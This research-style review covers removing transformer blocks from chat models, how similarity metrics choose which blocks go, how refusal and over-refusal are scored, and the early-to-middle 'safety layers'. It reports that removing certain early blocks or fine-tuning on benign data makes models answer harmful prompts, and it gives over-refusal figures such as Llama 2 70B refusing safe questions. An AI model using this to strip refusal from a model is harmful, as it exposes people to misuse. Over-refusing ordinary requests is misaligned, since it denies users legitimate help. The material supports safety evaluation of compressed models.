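# Refusal behavior after removing transformer layers that similarity metrics judge redundant

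## Transformer blocks, refusal and depth pruning

A developer who wants a chat model to run faster or fit on a smaller machine can delete some of its transformer blocks, the stacked processing units in a language model. The shortened model still answers questions, and its scores on the usual benchmarks often stay about the same. Those scores don't show whether it still refuses harmful requests, and most developers who shorten models don't report testing this.

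In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed 10 of the 40 blocks of Llama 2 13B, Meta's open 13-billion-parameter model. They used a similarity metric to choose blocks whose output was almost the same as their input. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 55.0 to 52.2 according to the paper's introduction, but only to 54.69 according to its results table. The thirteen benchmarks in that table cover reasoning, language, knowledge, examinations and reading comprehension, but not refusal. This is typical. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) observe that most work on deleting blocks reports multiple-choice accuracy or perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

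Good scores on such tests are weak evidence about safety. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared how much ability 17 compressed models had kept with a safety score based on jailbreak resistance, refusal of misuse and over-caution. The rank correlation was −0.04, effectively zero. Only one of the 17 models had whole blocks removed, so the result is more relevant to compression in general than to block removal.

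### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own. The block then adds its result to the vector it received:

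h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the input vector to block l, and f stands for everything that block computes. Each block has its own weights, so each has its own f. Many papers call a block a layer.

Block l can be deleted because its output f is added to its input h(l). Without the block, h(l+1) equals h(l). The next block still receives a vector of the same dimension, so the model runs without any change to the remaining weights.

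It no longer computes the same thing, though. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write the final vector as the original input plus the contributions of all the blocks. For a model with three blocks:

h(3) = h(0) + f₀(h(0)) + f₁(h(1)) + f₂(h(2))

Deleting the middle block leaves

h(0) + f₀(h(0)) + f₂(h(1))

The f₁ term is missing, and the last block now takes h(1) as input instead of h(2). If f₁ added very little, h(1) and h(2) are nearly the same, and the last block's output should hardly change. In a deep model the error passes through every later block, which is why Gromov and colleagues expected early deletions to do more harm than late ones.

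In their tests, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat until 45–55% of the blocks were removed in Llama 2 models, about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. It then dropped to the level of random guessing. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell with any deletion, so a flat MMLU curve does not show that the model's other abilities are intact.

### What post-training adds

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and post-training turns it into a chat model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the common post-training methods. Supervised instruction tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it using people's judgements of answers, and constitutional AI replaces many of those judgements with a model's judgements based on written principles. Preference-based optimisation uses pairs of better and worse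 answers. Safety training often produces what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls "refusal mechanisms", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

These methods usually adjust the weights of existing blocks without adding new ones, so whatever produces refusal is in the same stack that the developer shortens. Other researchers locate much of it in a band of early-to-middle blocks called the safety layers.

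Some chat models rarely refuse unsafe prompts even before pruning. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that an early instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B complied with even the most unsafe prompts in their set. A pruning experiment on such a model could not reveal much damage to refusal.

Studies classify refusals differently. Röttger and colleagues sort answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which includes answers that decline and then help anyway. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies answers by what the model provides, so an answer that opens with an apology and then supplies everything counts as full compliance. It also distinguishes explicit refusals from implicit ones, which contain no direct refusal phrase. For example, a model can answer a harmless question instead of the one the user asked.

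Shortened models can produce answers too garbled to count as either help or refusal. Such an answer fits Li and colleagues' definition of non-compliance because it doesn't provide what was requested, but it is not evidence that the model detected a harmful request.

### Scoring refusals

The scorer that takes the least compute searches for a list of phrases. Dhoka and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if any of 27 phrases appears in its first 300 characters. One of them labelled 240 answers by hand without seeing the scorer's labels, and the two sets of labels matched on 92% of the answers. The scorer caught 88% of the refusals. An earlier version missed refusals written with a typographic apostrophe, which Llama 3.2 uses.

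Dhoka and colleagues acknowledge that even the corrected list misses some indirect refusals. Phrase matching can also count an answer as a refusal when the model refuses first and complies afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of the model's answer could shift the measured success rate of attacks by up to 30%.

Many researchers therefore use a judge model, a second language model that classifies the answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge, WildGuard, with phrase matching on answers to XSTest prompts. WildGuard matched the human consensus on 96.3% of answers, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. The human annotators agreed with one another on 89.7–95.3%, so the judge was about as consistent as a person on this material. Li and colleagues' judge matched the human label for whether a model had complied on 95 of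 100 answers.

For a comparison before and after pruning, the choice of scorer matters more than these percentages suggest. If the shortened model refuses in less standard wording, a phrase list will miss refusals that a judge might catch, so refusal will appear to have dropped. But judges rate content and may mistake on-topic nonsense for help. In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) first discard broken text, then combine a judge with a check for common refusal openings. They discard an answer if more than a quarter of its three-word sequences repeat earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice.

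Measured refusal also depends on the prompts. AdvBench contains 520 short harmful instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud and weapons. It was released with a study of attacks on chat models, and many later studies reused it as a test of refusal, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). Aligned models refuse its plain prompts nearly 100% of the time, so a large drop is easy to see but well-trained models are hard to tell apart. Many of the prompts also differ only superficially, as a practitioner remarks in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), so the set provides less evidence than its size suggests. HarmBench is broader, with 510 harmful behaviours that include requests for copyrighted text, requests that refer to a supplied passage, and 110 that come with an image.

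XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar words. For example, a safe question about how to kill a Python process is matched with an unsafe prompt about killing a person. The safe prompts are included because a model can do well on harmful prompts by refusing far too much. Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, and it treated a question about where to buy a can of coke as a request for illegal drugs.

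### Refusal rate, over-refusal and the refusal gap

The refusal rate is the share of prompts of a given kind that the model declines to answer. Over-refusal means refusing harmless prompts. Azizi and colleagues combine the two rates in the refusal gap:

refusal gap = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

Suppose that four invented models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

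| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Cautious | 95 | 45 | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 |
| Permissive | 55 | 5 | 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 |

The first two models behave in opposite ways, but both correctly have a refusal gap of zero because neither treats harmful requests differently from harmless ones. However, the gap doesn't show how many harmful requests a model helps with. In the other two rows, the permissive model helps with 45 and the cautious one with at most 5, yet their gaps are equal, so the gap should be reported with the two underlying rates.

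Dhoka and colleagues report a balanced score, the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on benign ones. If every answer counts as either a refusal or compliance, the balanced score equals (1 + refusal gap) / 2, so a gap of zero gives a score of 0.5. Their unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refuses 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones, which gives a gap of 0.46 and a balanced score of 0.73. Neither number alone shows that the model refuses about half of the benign prompts.

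A gap near zero can also mean that the model has stopped working. Azizi and colleagues cut Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary chat model, to half its blocks and recorded refusal rates of 93.8% on harmful prompts and 98.4% on harmless ones, a gap of −0.046. The shortened model solved under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 73% for the full model. They describe a model at this level as neither refusing nor helping, so a refusal score for a shortened model means little without a measure of its ability.

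### Why developers remove whole blocks

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero where they seem unimportant. The weight matrices keep their size, so memory use does not fall. According to *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), any gain in speed needs specialised software and is unreliable. Such hardware and software demands led researchers to structured pruning, which removes whole parts of the model, according to *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* (2026). Width pruning narrows the blocks by cutting attention heads, neurons, or rows and columns of the matrices. Depth pruning removes entire blocks and leaves the rest at full width.

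von Rad and colleagues measured what each approach saves on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 blocks. The width-pruned and depth-pruned versions come from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

| Version | Tokens per second | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41,498 | 20.39 GB |
| Half the single weights set to zero | 42,337 | 20.39 GB |
| Width-pruned to about half size | 68,595 | 13.67 GB |
| Depth-pruned to 16 blocks | 78,606 | 13.73 GB |

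Zeroing weights in a fixed pattern that the hardware supports raised speed to over 71,000 tokens per second but did not change memory use.

Depth pruning has a larger speed advantage when a model serves one user at a time. In *Shortened LLaMA*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed a fifth of the parameters of LLaMA 7B in several ways and generated text for a single request. The original model produced 53.7 tokens per second, the depth-pruned models 66.0, and the width-pruned models 40.5 to 43.2, which is slower than the original. Their explanation is that a GPU generating one token at a time spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, so smaller matrices help little, and matrices of awkward sizes use the hardware poorly. NVIDIA's width-pruned model has rounder dimensions, which may partly explain why it did speed up. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) also reports steady speed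 gains from removing blocks and limited gains from narrowing them.

Depth pruning produces faster but less accurate models than width pruning. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), who built the two NVIDIA models, measured average speedups of 2.7 times for depth and 1.8 times for width in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*. Before post-training, the width-pruned model scored 41.2 on school mathematics and the depth-pruned model scored 16.8. Depth pruning remains attractive because it is simple. Removing a block also removes its share of the parameters, computation and working memory, and the shortened model runs on standard software.

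Sreenivas and colleagues pruned pretrained models before post-training, so any refusal training in that stage would act on the blocks that remained. Developers who prune a finished chat model delete blocks after it has learned to refuse, and no further training follows unless they add it. They usually add healing, a short training run that recovers abilities lost in pruning. Gromov and colleagues healed their models on general web text, while Dhoka and colleagues included answers to harmful requests in their training data.

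## How similarity metrics choose the blocks to delete or merge

A block that leaves the residual stream almost unchanged looks safe to remove. Developers find such blocks by running sample text through the model and comparing the vectors that enter each block with those that leave it. This method is appealing largely because it needs no labelled data, gradients or training.

The best-known methods date from 2024, and their original tests mostly used Llama 2 and models of similar age. Those scores help show which abilities fail before others, but they don't predict which abilities a current model would keep.

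### Block Influence and ShortGPT

Men and colleagues named their method ShortGPT. It has four steps:

1. Choose a calibration text, the sample on which to compute the metric. They use unlabelled passages from PG19, a collection of books.
2. Run the model on this text and record every token's vector before and after each block.
3. Compute the Block Influence of each block.
4. Sort the blocks by Block Influence and delete the lowest-scoring ones until the model reaches the target size.

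The method deletes all the selected blocks at once, without recomputing the scores after each deletion, even though removing a block changes the input to the blocks that follow.

Block Influence is one minus the average cosine similarity between a block's input and its output:

BI(l) = 1 − average of [ h(l) · h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖) ]

A block's score is one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output vectors, averaged over all tokens in the calibration text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a score near zero marks a block as redundant.

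Suppose a block turns the vector (3, 4) into (4, 4). The dot product of the two vectors is 28 and their lengths are 5 and about 5.66, so the cosine is about 0.99 and the Block Influence is about 0.01. If the block had doubled the vector to (6, 8), its score would be zero, because the cosine depends only on direction.

Men and colleagues compared this ranking with simpler ones, such as deleting blocks from the start or end of the model. Block Influence did best overall. Deleting from the end did well on MMLU but gave poor perplexity. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) proposes a measure of how the residual stream builds up over the whole model, but reports that Block Influence is still better for choosing which single blocks to skip.

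### Why later blocks get low scores

Most large language models use pre-norm, meaning that each block rescales its input to a standard size before processing it. Each block therefore adds an update of about the same size to the residual stream, whatever the block's depth. The stream keeps growing, so later updates change its direction less. Men and colleagues show that in a model with random starting weights, the stream's magnitude grows roughly with the square root of the number of blocks.

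Suppose, as a simplification, that every block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. After l additions the stream has length √l, and the cosine between the next block's input and output is √(l / (l + 1)).

| Additions already in the stream | Cosine for the next block | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All the blocks in this example add the same amount, but the later ones have far lower Block Influence scores. A low score means that a block adds little compared with what has already accumulated, but the block may still matter to the answer. The proof covers only untrained models, but Men and colleagues measured the same pattern in trained ones.

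The last block is an exception. By this reasoning it should be the most redundant, but removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its attention part had almost no effect (7.65), while removing only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35. Men and colleagues think this MLP is part of the step that turns the vector into a next-token prediction.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers another reason for redundancy in deep blocks. The attention part of a block is made up of units called heads, and some heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries little information. These heads are concentrated in the deeper blocks. Removing them barely changes accuracy, while removing other heads has less predictable effects and sometimes lowers it.

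### Angular distance and runs of blocks

Gromov and colleagues score a whole run of neighbouring blocks at once. They fix the number of blocks to remove, n. For every possible starting block l, they compare the vector that enters block l with the vector that enters block l + n:

d(l, n) = (1/π) × arccos[ h(l) · h(l+n) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) ]

Angular distance measures how much the direction of a model's internal vector changes across a run of n blocks. It is 0 if the vectors entering and leaving the run point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. The method averages this distance over many texts for each possible starting block and chooses the start with the smallest average. It then deletes the n blocks from that point and connects the layers on either side. An optional last step, called healing, fine-tunes the shortened model briefly to repair the damage.

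For one block and one token, angular distance and Block Influence can each be calculated from the other. A cosine similarity of 0.98 gives a Block Influence of 0.02 and an angular distance of about 0.064. Gromov and colleagues did not expect their choice of formula to matter much.

ShortGPT's Block Influence metric averages over every token, while Gromov and colleagues use only the last token of each text. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector depends on the whole text.

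Scoring a run of blocks also shows whether their changes add up or cancel, which single-block scores miss. For example, two neighbouring blocks that each turn the vector by 10 degrees each have a Block Influence of about 0.015. If both turn it in the same direction, the pair has an angular distance of 20/180, or 0.11. If the second block turns the vector back, the distance is zero and the pair looks entirely redundant, although deleting only one block would leave the vector 10 degrees off.

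### Merging blocks instead of deleting them

Deletion throws away everything a block has learned. Merging methods fold some of its weights into a block that stays.

Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024), in *LaCo* (short for Layer Collapse), combine a block with the m blocks that follow it:

θ* = θ(l) + [θ(l+1) − θ(l)] + … + [θ(l+m) − θ(l)]

Here θ(l) stands for all the weights of block l. The merged block keeps the earliest block's weights and adds each later block's difference from them. If a weight has the values 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 in three consecutive blocks, the merged value is 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. Deleting the two later blocks would leave 1.0. The merged value is larger than all three original values, so it is not an average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete theoretical proof that the method should work.

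When m is 1, the formula reduces to θ(l+1), which is equivalent to deleting block l. Yang and colleagues used this case to test whether merging helps, removing the same share of parameters from Llama 2 7B with each method. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the model scored 48.61 after deletion and 55.69 after merging.

LaCo works from the end of the model towards the start. On Llama 2 7B, it merges four blocks into one, then runs ten Wikipedia sentences through the original and merged models and compares their final vectors. If the average cosine similarity is above 0.65, LaCo keeps the merge and moves two blocks towards the start. Otherwise it discards the merge and tries again one block earlier. Merging four consecutive blocks between blocks 10 and 19 left the cosine above 0.996, so one merge there changes the final vectors little. But a threshold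 of 0.65 allows an angle of about 49 degrees, so by the end the final vectors can be quite different from the original ones.

Scores on three benchmarks were similar when the calibration text ranged from 5 to 200 sentences and when it came from books instead of Wikipedia. All of the text was ordinary prose, so these results don't show what would happen if it consisted of harmful requests.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning via Merging*, use a weighted average, in a method they call MKA. They first reduce each block's vectors to a simpler map that preserves which inputs lie close together. They then measure how much information two blocks' maps share, which gives a similarity score S, and merge sufficiently similar blocks:

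θ* = S × θ(l) + (1 − S) × θ(m)

With S = 0.9 and weights of 1.0 and 1.2, the merged weight is 1.02. In a 32-block model, the process merges blocks 31 and 32, then merges the result with block 30, and so on. The closer S is to 1, the closer the merged block is to a copy of one of the two, so merging two very similar blocks is almost the same as deleting one of them. Consistent with this, merging gave MMLU scores very close to those from deleting blocks from the end on four of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested.

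*Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses LaCo's formula but lets the number of merged blocks vary. The window starts at the highest block the method may change and grows towards the start of the model as long as the final vectors stay similar enough to the original ones. When similarity falls below the threshold, the method closes the window and opens a new one. A long stretch of similar blocks can therefore become a single block, while blocks in a more varied stretch stay separate.

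Ding and colleagues report average scores on seven tests of common-sense reasoning and reading.

| Model | Original | 20% pruned | 35% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 61.9 | 51.9 |
| Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama | 65.9 | 62.6 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.2 | 67.0 | 57.7 |

At 20% pruning, their method beat the other depth-pruning methods they tried on all three models. At 35% on Llama 2 7B, it came slightly behind Shortened LLaMA (52.3), which deletes blocks.

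Merging a model's own blocks may have limits, however carefully a developer sets the weights. *GPTailor* (2025) tuned both which of a model's blocks to merge and the weight of each. The result beat several simplified versions of the paper's method but did worse than the full method, which is not restricted to merging blocks from a single model.

A developer can also train a small network to replace the deleted blocks. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* does this for a set of consecutive blocks. Men and colleagues tried a similar repair on Llama 2 7B, replacing the deleted blocks with small MLPs and retraining the model on 50 billion tokens. The average score rose only from 41.2 to 43.2, compared with 47.8 for the original model.

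### Which blocks the methods remove

Men and colleagues list the blocks that ShortGPT deleted from four base models, which had no chat training. Block numbers start at 0. Baichuan 2 is a family of Chinese and English models.

| Model | Number of blocks | Deleted blocks | Depth fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 21–29 | 0.66–0.91 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 26–35 | 0.65–0.88 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 32 | 22–30 | 0.69–0.94 |
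| Baichuan 2 13B | 40 | 26–35 | 0.65–0.88 |

Although ShortGPT scores blocks one by one, it removed consecutive blocks from each model. The removed section starts about two-thirds of the way through the model, after the early-to-middle safety layers, and ends before the last block.

Gromov and colleagues found much the same with angular distance. The most similar runs of blocks were usually deep in the model, while runs that included the last block were among the least similar. But in the Qwen family they also found "islands" of high similarity among the early blocks, so a similarity metric may sometimes select early blocks for removal.

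Which blocks look similar also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Ding and colleagues compared every pair of blocks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether inputs that look alike in one block also look alike in another. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two Vicuna models, neighbouring blocks in the middle formed patches of high similarity. *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, adds that the first two blocks and the last were less similar to the rest, and its method left those three alone. Liu and colleagues instead found the highest similarity in the later blocks, and their method, MKA, merges the last block along with its neighbours.

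*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, summarizes recent work on Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi-2 and DeepSeek models, which still reports most redundancy in the middle-to-late blocks. It also cites a 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, separate from *Shortened LLaMA*, which found that the pattern in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the calibration objective, the goal against which researchers judge redundancy. If so, redundancy depends partly on how it is measured, and a block that is redundant for predicting book text may not be redundant for other purposes.

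There is less evidence on newer models than the publication dates suggest. The similarity maps that Ding and colleagues published in 2026 cover models released in 2023 and 2024.

### Which abilities survive

Men and colleagues reused the models, tests and compression level from LaCo, so the two methods are easy to compare. Both methods removed nine of the 32 blocks of Llama 2 7B.

| Test | Original | ShortGPT | LaCo |
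|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 26.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 64.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.9 | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 55.7 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 15.6 |

Whether ShortGPT or LaCo looks better depends on the test. The ShortGPT model kept nearly all of its MMLU score but could no longer write a usable summary. The LaCo model could still summarise, but its MMLU score was close to 25, the score expected from random guessing.

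Deleting blocks can damage a model in ways that raise its perplexity without lowering its MMLU score. Men and colleagues deleted nine blocks from a version of Llama 2 7B with its weights stored at lower precision. Its MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4, while its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8.

These results do not carry over well to the newer Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues removed 11 of its 32 blocks. With ShortGPT, the MMLU score fell from 66.3 to 43.0. With MKA, it fell only to 64.9, but the HellaSwag score fell from 74.5 to 51.3. ShortGPT removed a somewhat larger share of the blocks here than it did from Llama 2, which may explain part of the difference. Gromov and colleagues suggest that small models trained on a lot of text for their size may have fewer redundant parameters, which could also explain such differences.

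Depth pruning is commonly said to preserve multiple-choice scores but damage written answers, which include refusals. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to rank a few given answers. When it writes an answer, each mistake becomes part of the input for the next word, and Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate this way.

The summary is roughly right, but Gromov and colleagues found exceptions in both directions. Llama 2 70B lost accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, with any amount of pruning. When the same model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy initially stayed flat as blocks were removed, just as it did without the reasoning. They concluded that the deeper blocks matter more for complex computation than for recalling knowledge, and that the length of the answer matters less.

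In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the blocks from several chat models, either choosing them by Block Influence or taking the last ones. They then retrained the shortened models on the original models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tests that required written answers.

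More favourable training narrowed the gap between the shortened models and the originals but did not close it. All the weights of the shortened models were retrained on practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the models were then tested on new problems from the same set. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the original. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

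Earlier researchers mainly blamed such failures on repetitive text, according to Shrestha and colleagues, who tested this explanation by removing one block at a time. Some removals sharply lowered mathematics or coding scores while the text remained fluent. Without block 24, Mistral 7B gave a valid answer and then kept rambling, but its scores barely changed.

The models often lost the ability to do simple arithmetic. One shortened model set up a word problem correctly and then calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Accumulating errors cannot be the whole explanation, because Shrestha and colleagues also tested sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. After they removed a quarter of the blocks, average accuracy across three models fell to 29%, and retraining recovered only part of the loss.

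Generated code degraded in a similar way. Removing block 23 from Qwen2.5 7B sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets. Retrained models still left brackets unbalanced and used undefined variables.

Long retraining did not solve the problem either. NVIDIA trained its 16-block Llama 3.1 8B on about 94 billion tokens after pruning. Shrestha and colleagues trained it further on written answers, and it still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. They treat this result as suggestive because NVIDIA chose the blocks differently and removed twice as large a share as they did. NVIDIA reported better results after additional stages of post-training.

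The single-block removals also show that a block's apparent importance depends on the test. Summaries stayed largely stable when one block was missing, so a developer who looked only at summaries would conclude that most of these blocks were dispensable, but mathematics and coding scores could collapse. The positions of the blocks whose removal did damage varied between models and between tasks in the same model. Removing some early blocks made little difference in Qwen2.5 7B, as did removing some deeper blocks in Llama 3.1 8B.

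### Measuring the effect of removal instead

The main alternative to similarity metrics is to remove a block and see how the output changes. This can detect blocks that change their input very little but still affect the answer.

In *Shortened LLaMA*, which belongs to this group, Kim and colleagues rank blocks by how much perplexity rises when each one is removed, or by a gradient-based estimate of that effect. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* also accounts for how blocks depend on one another, since removing one block can change the value of another. With Llama 2 7B cut to 5.5 billion parameters, its method averaged 52.3% on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 50.5% for *Shortened LLaMA*.

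Measuring the output takes more computation, because each candidate needs its own test run. It also replaces the problem of choosing a calibration text with that of choosing a test. A ranking based on perplexity or common-sense questions protects the blocks that matter for those tests, but it doesn't specifically protect the blocks that matter for refusal.

Healing makes the choice of method less important when the cut is small. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares removing blocks chosen by their effect on accuracy with removing blocks chosen by cosine similarity. After a quarter of the blocks were removed and the model had a short healing run, the accuracy-based method kept 60.5% of normalised performance and cosine similarity kept 59.6%. Even removing blocks at random gave competitive results.

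Gromov and colleagues had already found that a simple rule could replace the metric if the model was then healed. The rule deletes the deepest blocks except the last, so removing eight blocks from a 32-block model means cutting the 24th to the 31st. On Llama 2 70B, accuracy soon fell towards guessing without healing, but after healing the rule nearly matched the choice based on angular distance. They took this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch where the remaining blocks are joined and does not teach the model anything new.

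The method of choosing blocks matters again with larger cuts. *Rethinking Layer Relevance* found that, after half the blocks were removed, healed models kept 42.2% of normalised performance with accuracy-based selection, 31.2% with cosine similarity and 20.5% with random deletion.

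## Where chat models recognise harmful requests and form a refusal

Similarity metrics mostly mark blocks in the last third of a model for deletion. How much deleting them threatens refusal depends partly on which blocks produce it. Researchers have looked for those blocks by comparing a model's internal vectors on harmful and harmless prompts, strengthening or removing blocks, copying weights between models, and searching the residual stream for a direction that controls refusal. In small Llama models, most of the evidence points to the first half of the blocks. The evidence is less clear in other model families, partly because the methods measure different things.

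### The safety layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) put every prompt inside the same template, so the text always ended with the same token. That token starts with the same vector whatever the user asks, so any later difference between two prompts at that position must come from the transformer blocks, where attention brings in information from the request.

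They took 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, drew random pairs from them 500 times, and ran them through four chat models. For each block, they measured the angle between the last-token vectors of a harmless and a harmful prompt, then subtracted the angle between two harmless prompts:

gap = average of [ angle(harmless, harmful) − angle(harmless, another harmless) ]

The subtraction matters because any two prompts on different subjects produce different vectors. A gap of zero means that a harmful prompt and a harmless one differ no more than two harmless prompts do.

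The gap is close to zero in the first few blocks, then widens quickly and levels off. The blocks where it widens give a first estimate of the safety layers. Three of the four models also have published pretrained versions, and these have no noticeable gap in any block. Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the safety layers.

A pretrained model may still have the relevant information when the gap is missing, because a difference shows up in the angle between whole vectors only if it is large enough to turn the vector. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, identified moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 checkpoints, including those from pretraining. But the direction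 associated with refusal in the finished chat model had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest pretrained counterpart. In this model, post-training seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism on top of moral distinctions that were already there.

### Finding the edges of the band

The angle curve gives only a rough range. To find its edges, Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied all the weights in a set of consecutive blocks by a constant close to 1. A constant above 1 strengthens what those blocks add to the residual stream.

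Multiplying blocks 7–12 of Llama 3 8B by 1.2 cut the number of harmful prompts the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. Strengthening blocks 6–12 also left 9, so this count could not show where the band begins. The researchers instead measured over-refusal, which varied more, by counting refusals on 721 harmless prompts containing dangerous-sounding verbs. They looked for the range of blocks that raised this count most when strengthened. Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, already refused many of these prompts, so they weakened its blocks and looked for the range that lowered the count most.

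| Model | Number of blocks | Safety layers | Depth fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Gemma 2B | 18 | 6–11 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Phi-3 mini | 32 | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 |

Block numbers start at 0. The lower boundary of the band is clearer in Llama 2 7B than in Gemma 2B. Extending the band by one block in Llama 2 7B, from 6–14 to 5–14, lowered the number of refusals from 297 to 189. The same change in Gemma 2B, from 6–11 to 5–11, lowered it only from 407 to 404, which is too small a difference to show where the band begins.

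The fall from 29 to 9 came with more refusals of harmless prompts. Llama 3 8B originally refused 139 of the 721 harmless prompts, but it refused 283 with blocks 7–12 strengthened and 371 with blocks 6–12 strengthened. If the harmful prompts were the full 520 in AdvBench, strengthening blocks 7–12 raised the refusal rate from 94% to 98% on harmful prompts and from 19% to 39% on these harmless ones, so the gap between the two rates narrowed from about 75 to 59 percentage points. These blocks strongly affect how readily the model refuses, but strengthening them did not make it better at telling harmful requests from similar-sounding harmless ones.

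A separate test supports this location. Further training on ordinary, harmless conversations can weaken refusal as a side effect. Llama 3 8B answered 5.8% of harmful prompts before such training and 44.4% after it. Li, Yao and colleagues repeated the training with the weights of some blocks frozen so they could not change.

| Frozen blocks in Llama 3 8B | Harmful prompts answered after training |
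|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| 0–5 | 59.4% |
| 6–12 (the safety layers) | 9.6% |
| 13–31 | 37.3% |

Freezing seven safety layers protected refusal far better than freezing the 19 blocks after them, so the number of frozen blocks cannot explain the result. But the later blocks were still present when the safety layers were frozen, and a short training run probably left most of their function intact. The test therefore shows only that refusal survives small changes to the later blocks, and deleting them could still break it.

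Li, Yao and colleagues suggest that a chat model works in three stages: the first blocks register the sentence, the safety layers detect malicious intent, and the remaining blocks analyse the meaning. They base this partly on attention maps, which show that the model attends mainly to words such as "how" and "the" before the safety layers, and to the key phrases of the request after them. The division is hard to take literally, since detecting intent requires some grasp of meaning. The evidence better fits a looser version, in which the model detects that a request is harmful before it has worked out a detailed answer.

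### What happens when early blocks are missing

Removing blocks is a more direct test of whether a model needs them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* to decide which blocks a defence should retrain. They found that four chat models began to answer plainly worded harmful prompts when certain early blocks were removed. Almost none of the later blocks appeared to contribute to refusal.

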